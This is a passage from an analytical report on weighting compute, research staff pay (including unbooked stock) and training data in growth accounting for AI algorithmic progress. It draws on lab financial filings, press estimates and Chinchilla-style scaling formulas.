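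This makes labor's weight too low and compute's too high. If the invented lab's last hire costs 50% more than her pay (with one-off hiring costs spread over the years she stays), labor's effective cost is $6 billion rather than $4 billion, and the weights become 50/50. When compute grows faster than staff, the recorded shares overstate the growth of effort and make the residual too small. Rationed compute has the opposite effect. A fast-growing lab probably has both problems, so correcting only one could make the estimate worse.

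Pay in shares is a larger complication. Anthropic grants its employees restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that mostly become theirs over four years. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026), the company had recorded no expense for these units by June 30, 2026, because they also depend on the public offering. If the offering had closed that day, Anthropic would have booked $2.9 billion at once and another $23.7 billion over the coming years. These figures cover other employees as well as researchers, but an analyst who took labor's share from the accounts before the offering would still set it too low.

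Adding the shares back raises the question of which value to use. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports a share buyback at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, in 2025. By May 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company estimated its own value at $965 billion, almost 16 times as much. (Each share gained less than that if the company issued new ones in between.)

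If the invented lab's researchers receive $4 billion in cash and shares worth another $4 billion when granted, including the shares at that value changes the weights of compute and labor from 60/40 to 43/57. If the shares later rise tenfold and the analyst counts them at the new price, labor appears to cost $44 billion and compute's weight falls to 12%.

For a new hire, shares are better measured at their value when granted, because that is what the lab agreed to give up to hire her instead of buying more chips. Any later gain is a return on holding the shares. Researchers hired years ago should be valued at what the lab would have to offer an equally good replacement today. That amount has surely risen, but not as fast as the company's valuation.

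Equity stakes can also distort the price of compute. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If a supplier charges less because it owns part of the customer, or charges more after investing, the recorded bill doesn't reflect the market price.

The corrections below are for the invented lab, whose books show a 60/40 spending split. Compute still grows fourfold, staff twofold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

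| Situation | Weights, compute/labor | Growth of research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books are accurate | 60/40 | 3.03-fold | −1% |
| Compute worth 50% more than its price | 69/31 | 3.23-fold | −7% |
| Too much compute booked, worth 30% less than its price | 51/49 | 2.85-fold | +5% |
| Last researcher costs 50% more than her pay | 50/50 | 2.83-fold | +6% |
| Shares added at grant value | 43/57 | 2.69-fold | +11% |
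| Shares added at ten times grant value | 12/88 | 2.17-fold | +38% |

If staff were growing faster than compute, each correction would move the residual in the opposite direction, and if both were growing at the same rate, the corrections would not change it.

### Research against final training runs

The weights so far only divide research effort among its own inputs, all of which the lab uses in the same year to do that year's research. Annual spending can't provide weights for research against final training runs.

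In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency is a stock that research adds to. A training run uses up its compute, but a method that the lab discovers this year can also help train next year's models. Charging all of this year's research spending to this year's model is like charging the full price of a factory to its first year of output.

The usual remedy is a constructed rental price, as for machines that firms own. For a stock of methods, this user cost is

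user cost = (r + d) × V

where V is what it would cost to recreate the methods today, r is the return investors require, and d is the rate at which the methods lose value. If research spending has grown steadily at a rate g, the stock is worth this year's spending divided by (g + d). So

user cost = research spending × (r + d) / (g + d)

Suppose the invented lab spends $5 billion on final training runs in addition to its $10 billion on research. Weighting by annual spending gives research two thirds of the weight. But if research spending has doubled every year, its logarithmic growth rate g is 0.69. With r = 0.2 and d = 0.3, the user cost of the methods is then about half of this year's research spending, or $5 billion, so weighting by user cost gives research and training compute equal weights.

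Annual spending overstates the weight of research whenever research budgets grow faster than the required return, as they have been. An account that combines training compute with the stock of research then gives training compute too little weight. If training compute is growing faster than the research stock, the account understates input growth and overstates the residual.

The correction isn't precise, because neither r nor d appears in a lab's accounts. With d = 0.1, research gets 43% of the weight in the example, and with d = 1 it gets 59%. The rate d is also hard to define, because a method that leaks to competitors loses much of its commercial value to the lab but still works as well as ever. An analyst who wants to explain the lab's spending needs d to measure the loss of commercial value, while one who wants to explain capability needs it to measure the loss of effectiveness. Chips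 the lab owns pose a simpler version of the problem, since the analyst should count a year's rent for them instead of the purchase price.

### A ninefold gap

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and compute replace each other, assuming that labs minimize costs. A commenter on their forum post about the work argued that labs' actual spending looks nothing like what this assumption predicts.

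The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Those figures imply elasticities of about 0.58 for labor and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of roughly 2.5. The commenter also put spending on researchers at around 0.28 times spending on research compute. If a lab minimizes costs, its ratio of spending on labor to compute should equal the ratio of their elasticities, but here the two differ by a factor of about nine.

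The commenter suspected that one of the assumptions was wrong, possibly because of equity pay, the difficulty of absorbing new staff, compute obtained through partnerships, or compute bought to earn revenue or to stockpile for later research. Whitfill replied with a better spending figure, a ratio of 0.7 for OpenAI in 2024 based on press reports, which reduces the gap to about 3.6-fold. He accepted the broader point that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities, since rapid hiring is expensive and large buyers of chips may get discounts.

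A gap of 3.6 is still large, but it comes from comparing an OpenAI spending ratio with a guess about Anthropic's elasticities that no data support. The ratio also counts salaries but not stock. Adding stock alone would close the gap if total pay were 3.6 times salary, which is not absurd for a lab whose value has soared. Rationed compute would widen the gap, to 5.4 if compute was worth 50% more than its price. The exchange is a good reason not to treat cost shares as measurements, though I don't think it refutes them.

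### What spending says about a lab's beliefs

Cunningham and colleagues argue that observed cost shares are informative even if labs don't minimize costs perfectly, because the shares still reflect what a lab believes about the marginal products of its inputs. They therefore treat the shares as a kind of bound on the weights.

This is a reasonable answer when a lab is free to choose but misjudges how useful its researchers are. Its budget will reflect the misjudgment, but people who run experiments for a living probably know more about the matter than outside economists do. The answer works less well when the lab isn't free to choose. A lab that cannot get more chips may believe that compute is worth twice its price, but its cost shares will not reflect that belief.

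Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether compute's cost share is an upper or lower bound on its weight. The answer depends on which inputs are constrained. If compute is scarce and the lab can hire freely at the recorded wage, the cost share is a lower bound. If hiring is also difficult, the true weight could be above or below the cost share.

A lab may also spend for reasons other than research. It might hire a famous researcher partly to keep her from a competitor, or reserve chips because it expects to sell their output to customers. Its budget then reflects what it believes will benefit the company, which may differ from what it believes will advance research.

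Asking the lab directly would avoid some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. If managers answered 1.3 times for researchers and 1.2 times for compute, the implied weights would be about 59% and 41%, whatever the lab had paid for either. The answers would still be opinions, but scarce chips and soaring share prices would no longer distort the weights derived from them.

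## What lab budgets show about the shares of compute and staff

Until labs answer such a survey, outsiders have to work out cost shares from company accounts. The fullest accounts so far are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later, on November 2, and added third-quarter figures. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so its figures come from press reports and outside estimates.

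### Compute as a share of revenue and of cost

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that this spending over the first nine months was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. The nine-month total was therefore about $18.8 billion, which leaves about $9.8 billion for July to September.

The other amounts below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Tom's Hardware, and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Dollar amounts are in billions.

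| Period | Revenue | Compute | All operating costs | Compute as share of revenue | Compute as share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 3.3 | 200% | 71% |
| Full year 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 12.65 | 160% | 58% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | 17.0 | 55% | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 58% | 56% |

Compute spending fell from 200% of revenue to 55% within a year because revenue grew 14-fold while compute spending grew only 3.8-fold. Quarterly figures swing further. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so compute spending fell from 250% of revenue to 48%.

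Compute's share of operating costs is steadier, but the total includes items unrelated to improving models. The 2025 total includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement with authors over pirated books, which could also be counted as a payment for data. The total for the third quarter of 2026 includes a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without these items, compute's share rises from 58% to 66% in 2025 and from 56% to 63% in the third quarter. Sales and marketing costs, which include the cut that resellers take, also grew 16-fold between the two first halves. Some of the fall in compute's share from 71% to 53% therefore came from selling more, and research may have used its inputs in much the same proportions as before.

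The denominator for shares of research effort should include only research inputs. Calculating it for Anthropic requires separating the compute and staff used for research from the rest, but the company publishes neither split.

### Which compute counts as research

To get a rough division of compute spending, Tom's Hardware starts with the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about $1.2 billion, or 51%.

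The $5.93 billion is a minimum, since part of the cost of serving customers may not be compute. It includes final training runs, which belong in the equation for capability and not in research effort, as well as experimental compute and the cost of running Claude inside the company. That last cost is internal inference compute when researchers use Claude and an office expense when sales staff do.

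Internal use of models may no longer be a small expense. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. That percentage doesn't measure how much compute the work used, because writing a large volume of code can take little compute compared with a single big experiment. The accounts therefore support a weight for compute as a whole relative to staff, but not a separate weight for internal inference.

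Labs' compute bills also leave out the chips that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own and use to sell access to the labs' models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting those chips would raise Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute by roughly a quarter each. Leaving them out would distort compute's share of a company's total costs much more than its share of research costs, because the cloud companies use those chips to serve customers.

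### What the staff cost

Anthropic's pay bill is harder to determine than its compute bill. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that the average employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month. With about 5,300 employees at the end of September, that comes to about $1.6 billion a quarter. This estimate is rough. Using $100,000 lowers it, because the reported average is higher, and using the end-of-quarter headcount raises it, because the company was hiring during the quarter.

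The $100,000 almost certainly includes stock, because $1.2 million a year in cash for an average employee would be extraordinary even in AI. Other figures support this. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with an actual operating loss of $567 million. The difference of about $3.1 billion is stock pay and charity, and subtracting the $2.0 billion donation charge leaves $1.1 billion for stock. Cash pay and benefits would then be roughly $0.5 billion for the quarter, or some $380,000 a year per employee, which is believable.

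The $1.6 billion still leaves out most of the stock, because Anthropic had not yet booked any expense for its restricted stock units. NDTV Profit reports that the company expects to spread the $23.7 billion due after the offering over a weighted average of 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that is about $2.8 billion a quarter, which is more than all the recorded pay and would bring quarterly staff costs to $4.4 billion. This total slightly overstates staff costs by including units held by contractors and other non-employees, but it also omits further grants that Anthropic has approved since June.

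Stock pay also changes labor's share without anybody doing more research. NDTV Profit reports that stock-based pay rose 7.7-fold, from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September. Recorded stock pay rose from 12% to 25% of the compute bill, mostly because each employee's stock cost the company more.

### The same quarter with different scopes

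The table below uses Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 throughout and varies only what counts as labor and compute. It assumes that research, training and internal use took 66% of compute, as they did in the first half of the year. Two other assumptions are guesses that no published figure supports: that researchers account for half of staff costs, and that final training runs take a third of the compute left after serving customers. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

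| Labor | Compute | Labor cost | Compute cost | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, pay as booked | All compute | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
| All staff, pay as booked | Training, research and internal use | 1.6 | 6.5 | 20% |
| Researchers, pay as booked | Training, research and internal use | 0.8 | 6.5 | 11% |
| Researchers, pay as booked | Research and internal use | 0.8 | 4.3 | 16% |
| Researchers, cash only | Research and internal use | 0.25 | 4.3 | 5% |
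| Researchers, with unbooked stock | Research and internal use | 2.2 | 4.3 | 34% |

Excluding compute for customers raises labor's share, while excluding staff who do no research lowers it. The first adjustment alone gives 20%, and the second alone gives 8%. With both adjustments, and with final training also excluded, labor's share is 16%, close to the unadjusted 14% for the whole company. The match is mostly coincidence, since a lab with a smaller sales force or more free users could show a wide gap between the two figures.

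Counting equity changes the result more than any other choice in the table, raising labor's share from 5% to 34%. The 5% figure is hard to defend, because few of these researchers would presumably stay for the cash alone. The 34% figure is easier to defend because it includes the stock the company gives up to keep them, though it assumes an even spread over 2.1 years, which is a simplification.

### What a ratio of 0.7 leaves out

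The best available figure for OpenAI is Whitfill's ratio of salaries to research compute spending, which was 0.7 in 2024. Labor's share of the two combined is therefore 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%.

These figures don't show that OpenAI relies more on people than Anthropic does, because they cover different years and count different things. The ratio leaves out stock. It may also include salaries of people who do no research, which would overstate the cost of research labor. The "research compute" figure could also be misleading. If a company books trial runs of its next model under training, the figure will omit a large part of its experiments.

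If OpenAI's experimental compute was really four times the amount labeled as research, labor's share would fall from 41% to 15% (0.7 / 4.7). If stock compensation also doubled the cost of staff, the share would be 26%. With doubled staff costs and the original compute figure, it would be 58%. These multiples are invented but plausible, and labor's share varies by more than 40 percentage points depending on which ones apply.

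Press totals for compute spending seem roughly right where Anthropic's filing allows a check, and the larger problem is what those totals include. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. Anthropic's accounts show $7.33 billion, which is 46% of $16 billion. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic's quarterly compute spending would double from about $3 billion to $6 billion in early 2026. The actual amounts, calculated from revenue per dollar of compute, were about $3.4 billion and $5.6 billion.

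### Rented chips, owned chips and the price of the last one

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. Their budgets would therefore be hard to compare even if all four companies published them.

A hypothetical lab buys $10 billion of chips, expects them to last five years, and pays its researchers $2 billion a year. If an analyst counts the whole purchase as this year's cost, labor's share of the combined cost is 17%. If the analyst counts only a fifth of the purchase price, as depreciation, compute costs $2 billion and labor's share is 50%. Neither share is right, because a constructed rental price includes both depreciation and a return on the money tied up in the chips. At 15% a year on the purchase price, the return adds $1.5 billion, which raises the cost of compute to $3.5 billion and makes labor's share 36%. A lab that rents chips pays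 something similar in its monthly bill, along with the provider's electricity and profit.

Some contracts fall between renting and owning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has agreed to five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, with rent of about $161.2 billion "excluding interest". If the company books the interest as a financing cost, it won't be counted as compute spending. At an assumed rate of 8%, with equal payments over five years, interest would add about a quarter to the cost. Only some of this capacity came online in 2026, so the omission should have little effect on the figures above, but later figures could give compute noticeably too little weight.

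Google and Meta pose another difficulty because their frontier labs share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, and that the rest goes to outside cloud customers and uses such as recommending content. Comparing DeepMind's payroll with all of Google's chips would therefore understate the importance of its researchers relative to compute by about half.

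Anthropic's third-quarter results also give a clue about scarcity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of its compute came under short-term commitments and "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. About half the quarter's bill was therefore at the higher price.

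The argument for cost shares depends on the price of the last unit of compute bought, which for Anthropic is the short-term price. A researcher who gives up an hour on a cheap long-term chip could save the company from renting an expensive one. All compute should therefore be counted at the short-term price, including the $4.8 billion bought more cheaply. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much the two prices differ. If short-term compute costs 50% more, this correction raises the compute bill by about a quarter and lowers labor's share from 16% to 13%, with pay counted as it appears in the accounts. If short-term compute costs twice as much, labor's share is 11%. Using the short-term price is more reliable than guessing what scarce compute is worth to the lab, though the lab may value another hour above that price if sellers have none left.

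Rising chip rental prices make it harder to compare budget shares over time. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had gone up by around 30% that year. A lab with fixed plans for chips and staff would have seen compute's share of its costs rise without using any more compute. If the increase applied to all of its compute, a 60% share would have become 66%. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that research had come to depend more on compute.

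Signed contracts are a poor basis for this year's weights. Anthropic recognizes the expense as compute becomes available, so capacity for 2029 doesn't belong in a cost share for 2026. The contracts do give some idea of where labor's share is heading. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts long-term commitments at $900.9 billion. About half of that is due through 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year, or 2.7 times the third-quarter pace. If research compute grew in proportion and the pay bill stayed the same, labor's share would fall from 34% to 16%. The pay bill will surely grow too, but a weight measured in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two.

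### How much weight staff can have

The available figures differ in what they cover and in how far one can trust them:

| Lab and period | What the figures cover | Labor's share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Salaries without stock, and compute labeled as research | 41% | Press reports, uncertain scope |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Cloud compute of $16 billion | No staff figure | Press reports cited by Epoch AI |
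| Anthropic, 2025 | Compute of $7.33 billion in total costs of $12.65 billion | No staff figure | Company accounts reported by Reuters |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use | No staff figure | Estimate by Tom's Hardware from the filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All staff with booked stock, and all compute | 14% | Arithmetic from unaudited accounts and a rounded pay figure |

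Growth accounting needs the cost of researchers relative to the cost of experimental and internal inference compute, which none of these rows measures. To estimate it for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, we can reasonably include the unbooked stock, attribute half of staff costs to researchers, assign a third of non-customer compute to final training, and value all compute at a short-term price 50% above the long-term price. Labor's share is then about 29%.

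That number depends heavily on the guesses about scope. Labor's share is 22% if researchers account for a third of staff costs and 38% if they account for three quarters. The share is 21% if final training takes none of the compute and 35% if it takes half. Combining the assumptions least favorable to labor gives 15%, while the most favorable ones, with no premium for short-term compute, give 50%.

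The record is therefore compatible with a labor weight anywhere from 15% to 50%, which leaves 50% to 85% for experimental and internal inference compute together. OpenAI's 41% falls within that range but hardly narrows it, because what the figure covers is so uncertain. A weight near 30% is a fair starting point for Anthropic in late 2026, but there is much less reason to use it for Google, or for any lab in 2020.

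Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among its inputs as one of the biggest unknowns that labs could resolve by publishing data. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates considerably by disclosing what it pays its research staff, including stock, and how much of its compute goes to final training runs. Disclosing the cost of running Claude for its own researchers would also help, since without it the weight on internal inference compute can only be guessed.

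## Giving data a weight when most of it is unpaid

Developers pay to collect, store and filter training text for language models, but most of the text itself is free, so its cost share is close to zero. Weighting inputs by cost therefore puts the whole effect of more or better data into the residual. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6 on compute and 0.3 on data, setting the data weight to zero raises the residual from 3 points to 6, and the estimated growth of algorithmic efficiency from 5% to 10%.

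Zero is the correct weight for free text if there is more of it than a lab can use, because the lab keeps adding text until another token would be worth nothing. Zero is too low if the lab runs out of text while more would still help. The price is still zero, but the shadow price, which is what another token would be worth to the lab, is positive.

### What the Chinchilla formula says a token is worth

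Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarized the results in a formula, usually named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test their findings:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

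If output is the inverse of reducible loss, the input weights follow from the formula. Adding 1% more tokens shrinks the last term by β percent, and the effect on reducible loss depends on how much of it that term makes up:

weight on tokens = β × (B / D^β) / (L − E)

weight on parameters = α × (A / N^α) / (L − E)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with fixed compute must give up 1% of the parameters to train on 1% more tokens. At the best split, this trade doesn't change the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the calculus, which gives α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β. The weights on parameters and data are therefore equal, and each is αβ / (α + β), or about 0.15.

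Accounts of AI progress usually list training compute, rather than parameters, as an input. With compute fixed, 1% more tokens means 1% fewer parameters, so the 0.15% gain from the extra tokens cancels the 0.15% loss from having fewer parameters. Compute therefore has a weight of 0.15 and data has a weight of zero.

An analyst who gives tokens a weight of 0.15 in addition to compute's 0.15 counts them twice, because compute already rises with the number of tokens. If parameters and tokens both double, compute quadruples, and the correct contribution is 0.15 × ln 4, or 0.21 log units. Adding 0.15 × ln 2 for the tokens raises it to 0.31 and lowers the residual by 0.10.

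These weights apply to loss, but their ratio would be the same for a capability index that depends on text only through the loss. Scale is a bigger concern, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less well the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of compute.

### When unique text runs out

Suppose a lab has only a fraction f of the tokens that would be best for its compute, and trains on each token once. It uses the spare compute to train a larger model. More text would now let it move back toward the best split, so data has a positive weight even with compute fixed. That weight is the weight on tokens minus the weight on parameters. The formula implies that data's share of the combined weight of compute and data is

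1 − f^(α + β)

The table uses the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, and the unrounded exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849 given in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original fit.

| Unique text, tokens | Parameters | Weight on compute | Weight on data | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion (the best split) | 40 billion | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 trillion | 161 billion | 0.09 | 0.12 | 58% |
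| 0.24 trillion | 403 billion | 0.06 | 0.18 | 76% |

If more than 2.4 trillion tokens are available, the weight stays at zero because the lab can ignore the surplus. Developers often train a small model on more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. An account of capability alone would then give the extra tokens a negative weight, since it leaves out those savings.

A lab with too little text can also train on it several times, which lowers data's weight considerably. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion unique tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Using the Chinchilla formula to convert this, reducible loss rose by about 2.5%. A fourfold cut in unique text therefore had an average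 weight of less than 0.02, roughly a tenth of the weight on compute. (An earlier example in this report supposed that data had half the weight of compute, which looks much too high for a lab in this position.)

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much fresh text would give the same loss as repeated text. They found a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Further passes are worth less, especially when the model trains on few tokens per parameter. With eight passes, a repeated token is worth on average 0.65 of a fresh one at 300 tokens per parameter, and zero or less at 5.

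These values give approximate weights. At 300 tokens per parameter, two passes over half the text are equivalent to one pass over 95% of it, and eight passes over an eighth are equivalent to one pass over 69%. Quadrupling unique text, from an eighth of the text to half, thus raises effective data by 37%, an elasticity of 0.23. Multiplying by a token weight of 0.15 gives unique text a weight of about 0.03. The same calculation at 5 tokens per parameter gives more than 0.2. Neither figure is precise, because the token weight is 0.15 only at the best split between parameters and tokens.

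When unique text is limited, more compute eventually stops helping. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss with a model of 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Within the range they studied, using more compute would raise the loss. At that point compute has a weight of zero and unique text has all of the weight, the opposite of when text is plentiful.

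That result comes from small models and one training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that an ensemble of models, each trained repeatedly on the same text, improved data efficiency 17.5-fold in a test of continued training. Better algorithms can lower the shadow price of text, so a data weight measured under one training method may be wrong for another.

Some kinds of text are also scarcer than others. To train Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13% of their GitHub code. A single weight on "data" averages over sources the lab has too little of and sources it has mostly left unused. Labs no longer publish the data mixtures for their best models, so outsiders can't tell how close those labs are to running out of each kind of text.

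### Putting a price on the corpus

Researchers have also tried to give data a money value, which would give it a cost share. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, writing a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and writing the Encyclopedia Britannica costs $85,560, though its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition.

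Even at these low rates, Kandpal and Raffel generally find that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The cost-share rule would therefore give data 91% to 99.9% of the combined weight of data and compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, if no text is repeated, 91% would be correct only for a lab with about 2% of the text it needs. A lab that faced these prices might well be that short of text, because it would buy far less. But labs got their text for free and chose how much to use on that basis, so replacement cost is a poor guide to what another token would add. Kandpal and Raffel are asking a different question, about what developers owe writers.

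Licence fees come closer to a market price. Kandpal and Raffel list deals that AI developers have made with publishers such as Wiley and Vox Media and platforms such as Reddit, but give no amounts. A developer that pays a licence fee expects the deal to be worth at least that much. However, the deal may also cover the right to display articles or protection from a lawsuit, neither of which makes a model more capable.

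Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known payment for books, was for downloading and keeping pirated copies. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that it covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, or 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's cost for a novel. The $3,000 is not a price for training, because the court had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. If the settlement were still counted as spending on data, it would give data a 17% share alongside Anthropic's $7.33 billion compute bill for 2025.

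*Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The cost of buying and scanning a book is a better measure of the price of lawful training text. If Anthropic had paid $20 a copy for five million books (invented figures), it would have spent $100 million, and data's share would have been about 1%.

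The cost-share argument works best for data that labs order from outside suppliers, such as answers and ratings written by experts, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practices and receives a score. A lab can order as much or as little of these as it wants, as the cost-share rule assumes. If the invented lab from earlier spends $500 million on such data and $5 billion on final training runs, data's share is 9%. That weight should multiply only the growth in contracted data, because the lab's supply of web text may have grown at a different rate.

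There is little public evidence on how much labs spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues report "minimal existing estimates" and suggest that analysts build partial ones from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Analysts also need to construct a rental price for any environment that a lab can reuse for later models. Running an environment requires compute, so part of the cost of producing this kind of data appears in the compute bill.

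The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, treats data that an organization produces for its own use as an investment. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis plans to value this data by adding up the costs of producing it. For each occupation, the agency multiplies the number of employees by their average pay and by the share of their work that creates data. It then scales up the total to include equipment and other costs.

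Suppose the invented lab has 200 employees who each cost $1 million and spend 40% of their time creating data. If a fifth of them mainly do R&D, the agency's adjustment for double counting cuts the 40% to 32%. Doubling the resulting $64 million to allow for other costs gives $128 million, or 2.5% of the combined cost of data and final training. This figure covers the work of assembling a corpus but not of writing it. It could be lower, because the standard excludes data created specifically for R&D, which may include much of the data an AI lab creates.

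| Basis for the weight | What it measures | Data's share of data and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for scraped text | What developers pay writers | About 0% |
| Chinchilla formula, plentiful text | Gain from another token with compute fixed | 0% |
| Four passes over the same text | Average gain from more unique text | Roughly 10% |
| Chinchilla formula, a quarter of the text needed, no repetition | Gain from another token with compute fixed | 58% |
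| Replacement cost | Pay for writing the corpus again | 91–99.9% |
| Book settlement, against 2025 compute | Compensation for pirated copies | 17% |
| Contracted data (invented spending) | What a lab chooses to pay for more | 9% |
| Sum of costs (invented staffing) | Work of assembling the corpus | 2.5% |

Only the rows based on training results or a lab's own purchases arguably measure what more data would add. For web text, those rows suggest a weight between zero and a small fraction of the weight given to compute, unless the lab repeats its text many times. Contracted data needs its own weight, but there is too little public evidence to set one.

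### More text or better text

The Chinchilla formula treats all tokens as equally useful. If a better filter makes each new token worth q old ones, the last term of the formula becomes B / (qD)^β. Choosing the best split of a compute budget C between model size and tokens is then mathematically the same as choosing it for the old text with a budget of q × C. Doubling the quality of the text therefore helps as much as doubling training compute. Doubling the number of tokens with compute fixed doesn't help if the split is already the best one.

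This improvement appears as a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency if an account counts tokens, but as growth in data, with no change in the algorithmic-progress residual, if the account adjusts data for quality. An analyst who lists compute as an input can't combine data quality and quantity into a single series, because quality has a weight of 0.15 and quantity has a weight of zero.

How an account weights data probably matters a great deal. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues from experience in the field that better data has contributed far more than most recent improvements to model design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) includes better data in its definition of software progress and acknowledges that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

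An experiment described in *pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the gain from updating the model design with the gain from updating the training data. The design went from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data went from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. The newer data produced the larger gain, but the essay warns against naively concluding that the work on models mattered much less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the two datasets differ in both size and quality.

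The scale of such experiments also affects the answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They attribute most of the rest to methods whose benefits grow with compute. A small experiment may therefore understate gains from model design and make data look more important than it is at the frontier.

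Progress that better algorithms don't explain isn't necessarily due to data. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on loss, and better data may improve benchmark scores more than it improves loss on a standard sample of text. If so, data quality could account for a small part of a residual based on loss but a large part of one based on the ECI.

Data filtering can reasonably be classified as either a method or an input. A filter is a method that researchers invent and can apply to new text, much like a better training algorithm. But a developer can copy and use the filtered corpus without knowing how the filter works, which makes the corpus look like an input.

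Either choice works if the account treats research effort the same way. The invented lab tripled its algorithmic efficiency while research effort grew 3.03-fold, so research productivity fell by 1%. Suppose better data contributed a factor of 1.5 to that tripling. If the analyst credits this factor to data, algorithmic efficiency only doubles. Research productivity then appears to fall by 34%, unless the analyst also subtracts the staff and compute that produced the better data from research effort.

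Forecasts also depend on what the residual contains. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text was probably a one-time boost, but that labs may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data, partly by automating its production. If filtering produced much of the past residual, projecting that residual forward would overstate future algorithmic progress.

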